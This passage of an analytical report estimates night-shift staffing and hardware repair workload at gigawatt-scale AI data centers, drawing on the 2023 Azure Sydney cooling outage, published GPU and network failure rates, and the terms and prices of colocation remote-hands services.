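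Nobody can count on reaching a stopped pump within five minutes, so an AI site needs standby pumps that start automatically and software that shuts down the computers if the pumps don't start. If these safeguards work, the site loses computing time during a cooling failure, but the hardware isn't destroyed. The night crew's job then becomes finding the fault, restarting the cooling plant and bringing the data halls back online.

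### The Azure outage in Sydney

An August 2023 outage in Microsoft's Azure cloud shows how a small crew can run out of time even in a conventional data center. Microsoft published a preliminary review on September 2 and a final one on September 21.

On August 30, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from one of Microsoft's sites in the Australia East region, in Sydney, and the grid voltage sagged. Chillers, which cool the water for the data halls, shut down at several of the site's data centers. Some restarted automatically, but someone had to restart 13 by hand. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reports that, according to the preliminary review, the chillers didn't send their pumps the signal to run.

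The night team went from one data center to the next, restarting the rooftop chillers in sequence. By the time the team reached the last five, the water in their loop was so hot that a protective mechanism kept them from starting. Those five served two adjacent halls, which had seven chillers in total and needed at least four.

The timeline below is in Sydney time and combines Data Center Dynamics' account with Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). The two arrival times come from The Register's *Microsoft admits slim staff and broken automation contributed to Azure outage* (2023).

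| Sydney time | Since the sag | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18:41 | 0:00 | Voltage sags |
| about 19:41 | 1:00 | Crew reaches the roof |
| 20:30 | 1:49 | Monitoring detects storage and database failures |
| 21:15 | 2:34 | Repeated attempts to restart the last five chillers have failed |
| about 21:20 | 2:39 | Chiller manufacturer's staff arrive |
| 21:34 | 2:53 | Microsoft decides to shut down equipment in both halls |
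| 22:12 | 3:31 | Chillers are running again |
| 23:30 | 4:49 | Hall temperatures are back to normal |
| 01:10 | 6:29 | Power is back on for all the equipment |
| 08:40 | 13:59 | Most services have recovered |

Shutting down the computers reduced the heat entering the loop, which let the water cool enough for the chillers to start 38 minutes after the decision to shut down. Microsoft would probably have lost less if it had shut the halls down earlier, but that would have meant cutting off customers while it still had some hope of restoring the cooling.

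The outage affected Bank of Queensland and the airline Jetstar, among others. Australia's energy market operator declared a major incident for its applications on Azure, according to Global-Roam's *Operational Incident beginning 20:40 on Wed 30 Aug 2023* (2023). The last services didn't recover until September 4, Sydney time.

Recovery also required a lot of manual work. Heat had damaged some of the storage hardware, and the diagnostic tools couldn't run on machines that were offline. Technicians had to remove and reseat components one by one to find which ones kept each machine from starting. In some cases, they temporarily put faulty parts back in to recover the data. Software problems added to the delay. An automated system marked some healthy machines as unhealthy, and Microsoft lacked well-tested tools for moving databases out of a failing group of more than 250,000.

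Microsoft called the night staffing "insufficient to restart the chillers in a timely manner" in its preliminary review and temporarily raised the team from three people to seven. If night shifts are 12 hours long, adding four people to each one requires about ten more employees.

Microsoft later changed its account, explaining that the three were only the people available to reset chillers and that other operations staff were also on site. The final review concluded that the existing crew would have been large enough if it had restarted the chillers for the most heavily loaded halls first. Microsoft has since adopted that order and updated the chillers' control software so that they should restart without anyone going to the roof.

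iTnews took a different view, arguing that more staff would only have reached the same result faster, because the chillers themselves were faulty. But speed was what mattered. The crew did restart eight chillers by hand, and the last five failed to start because their water had become too hot. More people working in parallel might well have saved the two halls. So might the same three people working in a better order, which would have cost nothing. Microsoft has some interest in playing down a staff shortage, but its explanation fits the sequence of events.

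Booth blames the design, arguing that the voltage sag should have triggered backup generators to keep the cooling running. He also argues that the operator should test how the whole site responds to such events. Either measure would have helped more than adding people to the night shift.

### People also cause outages

More people on site also means more people who can make mistakes. In Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026*, 92 percent of 220 respondents said human error had contributed to their significant outages of the past three years. Almost equal numbers called it a minor, a moderate and a major contributor.

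Respondents could choose up to three ways in which human error had contributed. They most often chose staff failing to follow procedures (59 percent), followed by incorrect procedures (36 percent), while 23 percent chose insufficient staff. Procedures therefore seem to be a more common problem than headcount, although the two are hard to separate because tired or rushed people are more likely to skip steps.

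Donnellan and colleagues found that 89 percent of operators with a recent damaging outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. The share was 87 percent in 2025 and 80 percent in 2024. Operators made these judgments in hindsight, when the missed step is usually obvious, and "better management" could include hiring more people.

Uptime treats human error as a contributing factor and usually records a technical failure as the cause. Its 2010 standard also counts managers' decisions about staffing, training and maintenance as human error. A generator that fails because nobody serviced it could therefore count as human error, even though the remedy is more human work. For these reasons, the figures don't show that an empty building would have 92 percent fewer outages.

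The surveys also contain little data on the outages that staff prevent. Van Loo gives some older evidence from a database where Uptime's members report incidents and near misses. Maintenance staff and technicians who noticed problems early accounted for 42 percent of the incidents avoided, compared with 38 percent for spare equipment. Day staff could do some of that maintenance just as well, so the 42 percent overstates the case for a night crew.

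A shift can also have enough people but lack qualified ones. Van Loo reports that Uptime's assessors found too few staff at only 7 percent of the data centers they visited, but inadequate qualifications at twice as many. One site had two or three people on every shift, more than Uptime usually saw, but only two people in its entire workforce were qualified to operate the equipment. On most shifts, the people present could do little more than call for help.

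### What one more person on shift buys

An extra round-the-clock post costs little compared with idle GPUs. It takes 4.9 employees, whose wages total about $270,000 to $460,000 a year at technician salaries of $56,000 to $94,000. The reference site has roughly $26 billion of servers and network equipment, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $26 million per MW. Spread over four years, that equipment costs about $740,000 an hour, whether or not it is running.

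The extra post therefore pays for itself if it prevents 20 to 40 minutes of full-site outage a year. Most failures affect only part of a site. If the outage is confined to one of eight equal buildings, the post has to prevent three to five hours of it. In Sydney, power returned about three and a half hours after the decision to shut down the two halls, so preventing one outage of that length across a whole building would roughly cover the cost of the post for a year.

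Whether an extra person would prevent an outage depends on how many are already on shift. The first qualified operator probably matters most, because someone can then respond to an alarm in minutes instead of an hour or more. A second can help with two-person jobs and keep watch while the first is on a roof. Additional operators help mainly when several things fail in different places at once, as in Sydney. Such failures are rare, and better automation can remove much of the need for the additional staff.

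Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute told Data Center Dynamics that there is no reliable rule of thumb for crew size, and that he would need to do the calculations before saying whether three or seven was right for Microsoft's site. At a gigawatt AI campus, a prudent company would probably want at least a few facilities operators on duty at all hours, plus guards.

Hardware technicians need less night coverage, because a failed tray can wait until morning. An operator could have most of them work days and keep one or two on at night for urgent network faults. The number it needs then depends less on covering every shift than on how many parts fail each day and how long each repair takes.

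## How much repair work the hardware generates

Repairing the computers and network at the 1,000 MW reference site would take about 90,000 hours of hands-on work a year, or full-time work for about 50 people. An operator would probably plan for a total workforce of about 1,000, so repairs would account for only a small part of it. The repair estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Operators publish how often training jobs stop, but seldom how often a technician has to open a machine or how long the repair takes.

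### From failures to working hours

The calculation is the same for every type of part:

Hours of repair a year = number installed × repairs per part per year × person-hours per repair

The number of technicians needed is the total yearly repair hours for all parts divided by the hours one technician spends on repairs each year.

If 5 percent of the site's 550,000 GPUs needed replacing each year, and each replacement took three person-hours, technicians would make 27,500 replacements a year, or about 75 a day, and spend 82,500 hours on them. With each technician working 1,800 hours a year, the site would need 46 technicians if they spent all their time on repairs, or 69 if they spent a third of it on deliveries, paperwork and waiting for tests.

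The relief factor doesn't apply here, because most hardware repairs can wait for the day shift. The 5 percent and the three hours are both guesses, and the calculation leaves out the network.

### Why most failures need no visit

A large training job spreads its work over thousands of GPUs that run in step, so one fault can stop them all. Jobs stop far more often than hardware breaks. *Leto* (2026), a paper on fast recovery from failures, calls a fault "fatal" if it requires a reset, repair or replacement before the GPUs can carry on. After other faults, the same GPUs can continue without one. An uncorrectable memory error, for example, may end one process but leave the GPU able to run the next. Even a fatal fault may not need a technician on site, since software can reset a GPU or reboot a machine remotely.

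Estimates of how often a restart alone is enough to fix a failure vary widely. *Leto* cites 73 percent of failures in a study of 256 GPUs, but only 22.7 percent of failures in large jobs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs over three months. Only 311, or 0.6 percent, were GPU memory errors, unavailable GPUs or disk faults, the categories that point most directly to a broken part. Errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, were the largest category, at 36 percent, and can come from bad hardware or bad code. For one common symptom, illegal memory access, Wan and colleagues traced 41 of 62 cases to users' code and 21 to the infrastructure.

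ByteDance's software removes a suspect machine from the job without first diagnosing the exact fault, and replaces it with a standby that has already passed its checks. In 19 of the company's largest jobs, removing machines flagged by live monitoring resolved 32.5 percent of failures, and undoing recent code changes resolved another 9.2 percent.

The best-known case is Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024, which used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes about 78 percent of the interruptions to hardware and reports that only three of the 419 required significant manual intervention.

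Technicians may have had more than three repairs to do, because the three cases are only those where people had to step in to get the training job going again. In the other cases, software could restart the job on healthy machines, but someone may still have had to repair the machines it left behind. Similarly, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures in one deployment, but it also describes machine failures, mostly from power faults, that the cloud provider had to fix.

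Faults that need hands-on repair include dead GPUs, dirty or failed transceivers, damaged cables, failed power supplies and coolant leaks. After an uncorrectable memory error, a GPU can substitute a spare row of memory for the faulty one at its next reset, so a technician has to replace the GPU only if the spares run out or the errors keep coming back.

### What the failure records show

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports a rare count of GPU replacements. It covers 448 of NVIDIA's A100 GPUs over 895 days and 608 newer H100s over 146 days, all in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta's operators replaced four A100s and two H100s, or 0.4 and 0.8 percent a year.

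These counts are small, and with only two replacements, the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent. Delta's GPUs were busy only 41 to 51 percent of the time, so a training cluster may be harder on its GPUs. Still, replacements were clearly rare compared with errors. The A100s logged 1,922 errors on the links between GPUs, and the H100s logged 24 uncorrectable memory errors.

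Unlike the older A100s, the H100s had no errors on the links between GPUs, but their memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU. Most of that increase reflects the size of the memory, which is 96 gigabytes on these H100s and 40 on the A100s. Failure rates from one generation are therefore only a rough guide to the next.

Meta has since published a larger record than the one for Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job with about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual for that generation, this is 10 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, down from 17 for Llama 3. Faulty GPU processors fell from the leading cause of interruptions to fourth because Meta aggressively isolated malfunctioning GPUs. GPU memory became the leading cause.

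For newer hardware, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs. The table converts these records to a common rate.

| Source | Sample | What counts as a failure | Failures per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 B200s, 55 days | Failure event | 22 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 GPUs, 54 days | Unexpected interruption of the job | 17 |
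| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | Unexpected interruption of the job | 10 |
| Wan and colleagues, one-month job | 9,600 GPUs | Incident that ended with removing machines | 10 |
| Wan and colleagues, three-month job | 9,600 GPUs | Incident that ended with removing machines | 6 |
| Cui and colleagues, H100 | 608 GPUs, 146 days | GPU replacement | 0.8 |
| Cui and colleagues, A100 | 448 GPUs, 895 days | GPU replacement | 0.4 |

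The highest rate is about 50 times the lowest, mostly because the studies count different things. The number of hands-on repairs lies somewhere between the number of machines removed from service and the number of GPUs replaced. A removed machine may pass its tests and return to service without hands-on work, and a technician may have to open a machine to replace a network card, drive or memory module rather than a GPU.

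In Meta's list of causes, 370 of the 678 interruptions started inside the server, with a fault in a part such as GPU memory, a drive, or a device on the PCIe connections that link a server's parts. That is 5.7 per 100 GPUs a year, close to the rate of removals in ByteDance's longer job. Some of the 370 needed no repair, and many of the drive failures came from a firmware bug. One bad machine can also cause several interruptions. Meta traced 37 cases of corrupted calculations to seven machines.

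IBM's experience is similar, according to a second-hand report. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If these rates are per machine, with eight GPUs in each, they amount to 3 to 7.5 failures per 100 GPUs a year.

A reasonable working figure is 3 hands-on repairs per 100 GPUs a year, assuming half of the suspect machines recover without a repair. The 5 percent in the first calculation therefore looks far too high for GPU replacements, but plausible for visits to a compute tray.

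The failure rate could be much higher. Salpekar and colleagues also report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times as often as their rate for the smaller job implies. Newer equipment or the longer network between buildings might explain the difference.

The other reason is that failures may depend more on the number of machines than on the number of GPUs. ByteDance keeps enough standby machines to cover simultaneous failures 99 percent of the time. For machines with 16 GPUs each, that is two standbys for a job on 128 machines and four for a job on 1,024. If ByteDance counts failures over one day, that works out to about 44 failures per 100 machines a year. The three-month job had 48, although its machines held only eight GPUs each. At 44 failures per 100 machines, the reference site's 138,000 compute trays would have about 61,000 failures a year, or 11 per 100 GPUs.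 This comparison is loose because the 16-GPU machines used a less powerful chip.

### New clusters and old ones

New hardware usually fails more often, because defects that escaped factory tests show up in the first weeks or months. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, notes that training on a cluster not yet in regular service made faulty GPUs more likely. In an earlier version of the Delta study, which covered 848 A100-generation GPUs, most severe memory errors occurred during the testing phase.

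*SIGMA* (2025) describes a system of about 1,700 to 2,100 new accelerators. The share available for work rose from 86.3 percent in March 2025 to 98.3 percent in the last month of the record, around the start of August. The operators were adding automatic fault detection and recovery during the same period, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the hardware itself becoming more reliable.

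If new equipment failed at three times the normal rate for its first three months, the first year would bring 50 percent more repairs than a later year. A campus that opens one building at a time would have some equipment in this early period for years. Failure rates eventually rise again as equipment ages. Wan and colleagues saw failures become more frequent late in their long training jobs and attributed this partly to prolonged strain on the cluster.

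### Optical links and cables

With two layers of switches, the reference site has about 1.1 million network links, or about two per GPU. Each GPU has one link to the first layer, and the network needs about as many again between the layers to carry all the traffic at full speed. Most of these links are probably optical. A third layer would add about 550,000 more.

Measured network failure rates are low. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, in which 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their first switch failed each month, or about 0.7 percent a year. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had a similar rate, with 0.6 interruptions from switches and cables per 100 GPUs a year.

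Engineers often plan for much higher failure rates. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, repeats an estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would suffer its first failure in less than half an hour if each link lasted five years on average. At that lifespan, about 20 percent of links would fail each year, nearly 30 times Alibaba's rate. The five-year figure is an assumption chosen to show how even reliable parts cause frequent failures in a large cluster, so it deserves less weight than the measurements.

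The measurements probably miss many minor faults. A link that flaps and recovers may never stop a job, but a technician may still have to clean it. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes four training clusters whose network can route traffic around a bad link. In one cluster, links between switches flapped constantly, but the operators treated fixing them as "a very low priority activity" because few of the faults did any harm. In one incident, all four links on a switch transceiver flapped for about a minute, and throughput dropped by about a quarter before returning to normal.

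Such a network lets the operator choose how much cleaning to do, with one exception: the transceiver on a server's own network card. If it flaps, the card loses all its connections and the job can't keep running, so technicians will have to deal with those faults however good the software is.

Better optics could remove much of the repair work. Co-packaged optics, which sit next to the switch chip instead of in a removable plug, are less exposed to dust. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) cites data from Meta in which co-packaged links ran about five times as long between failures. But a failed optical part may be harder to replace when it isn't in a plug.

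### How long a repair takes

Published repair times mostly measure how long a machine is out of service, which is a poor guide to labor. On Delta, the average was 0.88 hours for A100 machines and 2.2 hours for H100 machines, and most of that time was spent waiting for other users' jobs to finish and then rebooting. After one memory error, draining and resetting the machine took 19 hours, but no step required a technician to touch it.

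*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs faulty machines. Software tests the machine, identifies the part most likely to be at fault among more than 100 replaceable ones, and gives a technician instructions. After each repair attempt, the software tests the machine again. If the processor is suspect, the technician first reseats it, then replaces it if that fails, and finally replaces the motherboard. Each round of tests takes many hours, and the wait for a technician is even longer.

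A wrong diagnosis therefore means a second visit and another round of tests. When several GPUs disappeared from a machine at once, for example, Google's system recommended repairing the PCIe connections in 76 percent of cases and the GPUs themselves, which seem the obvious cause, in only 8.5 percent. In a trial on H100 machines, the system cut average repair time by 18 percent compared with Google's older, hand-written rules, but the trial covered only 225 repairs, so the true figure could be quite different. The system also raised the share of cases diagnosed automatically from 83 to 94 percent, with expert technicians diagnosing the rest.

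Wen and colleagues don't give hands-on hours, so an estimate has to start from the repair procedures. Two people might take 90 minutes to change a liquid-cooled compute tray, including draining and repacking, for a total of three person-hours. Reseating a cable inside the tray takes less time, while a repair that needs three visits takes much longer.

An hour seems a fair estimate for repairing a network link, since the technician may have to return to clean it after reseating it. A technician already in the right row can reseat it in minutes.

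### What dense racks change

At the Uptime Institute's reported average of 7.8 kW per rack, 1,000 MW would power about 128,000 racks. The reference site has only 7,700, so technicians spend less time walking and spare parts are easier to keep nearby. But each rack needs attention often, about seven times a year on the estimates below.

Liquid-cooled servers are harder to repair than air-cooled ones because the trays are heavy and each has coolant connections to check for leaks. A leak from a poor connection could damage the equipment below it. There are few records yet of how often this happens. Cooling problems caused 2 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, but those servers were probably air-cooled.

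Removing one compute tray stops only four GPUs, compared with eight in an older server, but the 72 GPUs in a rack work as one unit. A job that needs all 72 can't use the rack until the tray is back. A job set up for 64 can keep running with two of the 18 trays out, although the operator has to give the spare GPUs other work or leave them idle.

A failed switch tray affects every GPU in the rack. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports that each GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 rack has one connection to each of 18 switch chips, which are mounted two per tray. If one tray fails, every GPU loses a ninth of its connections to the other GPUs. On racks that have to be powered down for the repair, all 72 GPUs stop.

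The urgency of a repair depends on the value of the computing lost while equipment is down. The reference site's equipment costs about $1.35 per GPU per hour when its price is spread over four years. A compute tray that waits three days for repair therefore wastes about $390 of computing. A switch tray repair that stops a whole rack for four hours wastes about the same amount. The technician's three hours on the compute tray cost less than $160 in wages, so the repair is well worth doing, but there is little reason to call someone in at night for it.

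Spare machines let training continue while failed ones wait for repair. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 60 machines, with 480 GPUs, that had hardware problems almost every week. The team kept four more machines in reserve and swapped one in whenever a machine failed. Cui and colleagues estimate by simulation that a month-long job on 608 GPUs would need about 5 percent extra GPUs if recovery took 2.2 hours, but only 2 percent if it took five minutes.

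### The workload at the reference site

The table below applies the formula to the reference site. The rates for compute trays and links are based on the measurements above. The 3 percent rate for links is about four times the measured rate, to allow for minor faults that need cleaning. The rates for switch trays, power supplies and rack cooling, and all the repair times, are assumptions.

| Part | Number installed | Repairs per 100 a year | Person-hours per repair | Repairs a day | Hours a year | Full-time people |
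|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trays, counted by GPU | 550,000 | 3 | 3 | 45 | 49,500 | 27.5 |
| Network links | 1,100,000 | 3 | 1 | 90 | 33,000 | 18.3 |
| Switch trays | 69,000 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2,800 | 1.5 |
| Power supplies | 370,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 1,900 | 1.0 |
| Cooling parts and leaks, counted by rack | 7,700 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3,100 | 1.7 |
| Total | | | | about 150 | about 90,000 | 50 |

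The total is close to the 46 people in the first calculation. Tray repairs need fewer hours than the GPU replacements did, but work on the network makes up the difference.

If technicians repaired 45 trays a day and each tray was out of service for three days, about 540 GPUs, or 0.1 percent of the site's total, would be waiting for repair at any time. If the operator left every failed tray in place, the site would lose about 12 percent of its GPUs in a year.

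Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Full-time people, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link repairs per 100 links a year | 0.7 | 3 | 20 | 36 to 154 |
| Tray repairs per 100 GPUs a year | 1 | 3 | 10 | 32 to 114 |
| Person-hours per tray repair | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 36 to 78 |
| Hours a technician spends on repairs a year | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 50 to 75 |

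The staffing estimate depends most on the failure rate of network links, but only because of the five-year life that engineers use for illustration. If links fail at close to the rates at Alibaba and Meta, the rate of tray repairs matters more. The site would need 18 people with both rates at their low values and 218 with both at their high values, though neither extreme seems likely.

Co-packaged optics could reduce the total from 50 people to about 35 if they made links five times as reliable. A new site would need 73 people if its trays and links failed 50 percent more often in the first year.

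The 1,200 hours is probably more realistic than the 1,800, and would put the middle estimate at 75 people, still less than a tenth of a workforce of 1,000. The total leaves out work on the building's pumps, chillers and electrical plant, where staffing depends more on the need for someone on site at all hours than on the number of failures. It also leaves out guards, parts handlers and the people who install new racks. Even so, if operators employ hundreds of hardware technicians per gigawatt, either repairs take several times as long as assumed here or those technicians spend most of their time on other work.

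## Remote hands, manufacturers' engineers and contractors

A cluster's owner can use outside workers to repair it. Companies that rent data center space often buy hands-on work, known as remote hands or smart hands, for roughly $150 to $250 an hour during business hours. At those prices, a gigawatt site would do better to hire its own technicians. It would still need outside workers for repairs that manufacturers insist on doing themselves, and probably for much of the power and cooling work.

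Most published terms come from colocation companies, which rent space to many customers, and were written for ordinary servers. They are still useful because they detail how a repair works when the person who understands the machine is somewhere else.

### A remote-hands order, step by step

Suppose a server in a rented cage (a fenced-off area for one customer's racks) stops responding, and its owner in another city wants someone to turn it off and on again.

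The owner first opens a ticket. 365 Data Centers asks for an email that names the account, the building, the cabinet or cage, and the specific task, according to its *Remote Hands Policy* (2024). Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, gives trouble tickets priority over all other requests but accepts them only for interruptions of service, according to its *Smart Hands FAQs*. A customer who only wants a quick reboot has to place a Smart Hands order and pay extra to expedite it.

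Only people the customer has authorized can place an order. Under Equinix's *Support Plan Terms*, an authorized representative must also be reachable by phone while the technician works.

Equinix can require customers to give their instructions in writing and in more detail. Its contract for US government customers describes the service as following the customer's "express instructions". One of Law Insider's *Remote Assistance Services Sample Clauses* lets staff ignore directions they reasonably believe are unclear or incomplete.

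The operator's own technician can then walk to the cage. An owner who sends someone instead has to arrange entry. The hosting company Gcore requires one working day's notice, or three if the visitor brings equipment, according to its *Service requests*. Visitors may also need an escort. STACK (2025), a colocation company, provides visitor escorts as part of its paid remote-hands service.

The reboot takes a few minutes, and afterwards the owner will want evidence that it worked. STACK's technicians can take photographs, and Digital Realty's *Your 24/7 boots on the ground* offers the screen output from before and after a reboot. HPE, a server maker that also sells space in Digital Realty's buildings, bans customers from photographing the sites, but a customer with a private cage can ask the site's staff to photograph it.

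Equinix bills for remote hands in half-hour steps. Its *Pricing and Invoices* gives the example of an order with four tasks that take 10, 5, 15 and 25 minutes. The total is 55 minutes, so Equinix charges for 60. It charges separately for each technician, and work in two cages requires two orders.

### Prices and waiting times

| Company | Price per hour and billing | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| STACK, June 2025 | $250, or $375 outside business hours; 15-minute steps | Technicians on call at all hours |
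| EdgeConneX's *Professional On-Site Assistance* (2023) | $150 for non-technical help, $250 for technical help | Response within 4 hours for non-technical help, in business hours |
| Flexential's *Remote Hands service* | $220, with a one-hour minimum | Urgent jobs start at once if someone is free |
| Equinix | Customers see an estimate before ordering; half-hour steps | 36 hours at sites staffed around the clock, 4.5 business days elsewhere |
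| HPE, at Digital Realty sites | Rate set in each contract, with a one-hour minimum | Depends on the contract |

Minimum charges make short jobs expensive. A 20-minute reboot in the middle of the night costs about $188 at STACK and $220 at Flexential. 365 Data Centers bills at least two hours for any after-hours job. Customers who buy in bulk pay less. Equinix, for example, takes 5 to 40 percent off hours bought in advance.

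The waiting times are harder to compare, because a "response" may be no more than a reply. Flexential promises to acknowledge a medium-priority ticket within four hours, but schedules the work for when someone is available. Equinix's *Turnaround Times* is more useful to a customer because its 36 hours cover the whole job, although large installations and power audits can cause delays. At several sites, Rackspace commits to responding within one hour and completing the work within 24, and it calls itself the only colocation company with such a commitment. NTT's *Remote Hands services* also offers guaranteed response times in Europe, so Rackspace's claim may be true only of completion times.

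Guarantees for the building don't cover the customer's computers. Digital Realty promises in its *Service Level Agreement* to open a ticket within five minutes of a customer reporting an outage. The agreement excludes failures of the customer's own equipment and normally caps compensation for any service at one month's fee for that service.

At the reference site's equipment cost, a 36-hour wait to repair one AI compute tray would waste about $190, less than an hour of STACK's labor costs. If the fault stopped a whole rack, the same wait would waste $3,500, and paying to expedite the job would make sense.

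Remote hands suit customers who need only occasional help. At STACK's daytime rate of $250 an hour, a technician's yearly salary of $56,000 to $94,000 would pay for 220 to 380 hours of remote hands, or four to seven hours a week. A company that needs more than that should probably hire a technician, though benefits and training would raise the threshold somewhat. Buying all 90,000 hours of the reference site's yearly repair work at that rate would cost $22.5 million, while 75 technicians at the top salary would cost about $7 million.

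### What counts as a simple task

EdgeConneX separates its services by whether the work requires tools. The cheaper service covers logistics and simple troubleshooting without tools, such as checking a light or pressing a button.

STACK charges the same for both of its levels of service, which differ in how much guidance the technician gets. Level 1 covers tasks that technicians do unsupervised, such as power-cycling machines, swapping removable media and operating circuit breakers. Level 2 covers replacing components and testing fiber, "with appropriate guidance" from the customer. The levels don't follow risk very closely, since Level 2 also includes inventory checks, which are less risky than operating a breaker.

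Reseating is a borderline case. Law Insider's sample clause lists reseating or replacing circuit cards and drives alongside pushing buttons and reading display lights. That seems reasonable for a card in an ordinary server, where the technician only needs to know which card to pull. Reseating a cable inside a liquid-cooled tray takes more skill, because the technician has to disconnect the coolant first.

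Many companies exclude larger jobs from remote hands service or handle them separately. Equinix limits Smart Hands to visual and physical support, so its technicians normally won't troubleshoot a customer's applications. It handles complex projects, such as building a new cage, through another service that quotes a price in advance. Flexential asks for two weeks' notice of any job longer than an hour. Changing a liquid-cooled compute tray, a routine repair at an AI site, would probably take longer than that and so require the two weeks' notice. Standard remote hands would be enough for re-plugging a transceiver, but an AI site needs a faster service for replacing trays.

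### Engineers from the manufacturer

A manufacturer's support contract doesn't always include a person to do the hands-on work. Customers of HPE's service at Digital Realty have to supply someone whenever HPE needs a button pressed or an error message read. They can order remote hands for this at their own expense. Digital Realty recruits its own technicians for such work, as its job advertisement *Technician I* shows. The person at the rack may therefore work for Digital Realty and follow HPE's directions while the customer pays.

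Digital Realty also requires visitors to have a badge and government identification, and it bars customers from the roof, electrical and cooling areas unless they have written approval.

Manufacturers may also route requests through the site's operator. Pure Storage's *Pure Bare Metal Terms of Use* offers a four-hour response, day or night, for storage equipment that customers rent at Equinix, provided they contact Equinix's support team first. An engineer doesn't necessarily arrive within the four hours.

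Large AI sites divide responsibility in a similar way. At Abilene, fixing one faulty tray can involve OpenAI, Oracle and the manufacturer before anyone opens the rack.

Keeping spare parts on site avoids waiting for deliveries. If all 45 of the reference site's daily tray repairs required a new tray, and replacements took a week to arrive, the site would use about 315 trays while it waited. A stock of 370 would cover nearly all ordinary weeks. At about $190,000 per tray, including a share of the network equipment, that stock would cost $70 million, or 0.3 percent of the cost of the site's equipment. Many repairs need no new tray, so a smaller stock would probably be enough. But a defect in a whole batch could use up the stock in days, and repairs that needed a new tray would then have to wait for a delivery, however many engineers were available.

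### Maintenance firms and staffing agencies

Other contractors work at a data center for months or years instead of by the hour. A facilities management firm typically employs and supervises the electricians and mechanics who run the building's plant. A staffing agency pays the technicians it supplies, but the data center operator usually directs their daily work. In both cases the operator decides who gets a badge. Operators seldom publish these contracts, so it is hard to tell how much AI campuses rely on each kind. They probably use many contractors overall, since Virginia's audit commission estimated that contractors make up half the staff of a typical data center in the state.

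Smaller contractors sell individual visits. 8Dweb's *8D Remote Hands Ticket Checklist* (2021) covers engineers the company sends to sites run by Equinix, Digital Realty and others. The customer describes the work and 8Dweb supplies the engineer, but the building's security staff control entry. 8Dweb asks for a day's notice and tells customers to allow at least an hour for security and check-in. That would be acceptable for a planned installation but too slow for a cooling failure. In the Sydney outage, specialists who arrived within three hours were too late to keep the halls running.

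### When the expert is somewhere else

Remote hands divide a repair between someone who decides what to do and someone who does it. One specialist can then help many sites, and each site can hire people with less training. But the specialist knows only what the sensors and the technician report. An experienced technician might notice a strained cable or a faint smell of burning without being asked to look. The work may also stop if the two lose contact, which is presumably why Equinix wants the customer available by phone.

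Software can take over the specialist's part, as it already has for most repairs at Google.

Some Meta workers believe their own jobs are heading in that direction. In August 2026, Wired published interviews with current and former workers, mainly about the company's trials of maintenance robots. Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (2026) quotes one as saying that the company no longer wanted people who could think independently or do complex troubleshooting. The worker said Meta wanted "smart hands", people "just capable enough to follow AI instructions and not mess anything up".

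In reply, Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan cited "a major shortage of skilled workers" and said "we need more workers, not fewer", according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta has started programs meant to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. The company has also set up apprenticeships with trade unions, according to Techstrong IT.

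Both accounts could be true, since a company that is building quickly can hire more people while requiring less skill for some jobs. The training programs do little to address the complaint, because they are for the building trades and the worker was talking about troubleshooting computers. But the complaint is one anonymous worker's account of what an employer wants, and that worker may be worried about losing a job. Meta also has an interest in promising jobs while it seeks support for new data centers. Job advertisements and training records from before and after the change would be better evidence than either statement.

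If the worker is right, Meta is adopting the division of labor that colocation customers already pay for, except that software gives the instructions. This would make technicians easier to replace and affect how small and unskilled a minimum crew could be. But someone still has to deal with the faults the software gets wrong.

### Where remote hands fail

Remote hands work poorly for ambiguous faults because the customer has to name the task before anyone has looked at the machine. The customer may order a new GPU when the fault is elsewhere in the server. If a repair took three attempts, each a new order with Equinix's 36-hour turnaround, it would take four and a half days. A technician allowed to try the next step could finish much sooner if the tests between attempts were short.

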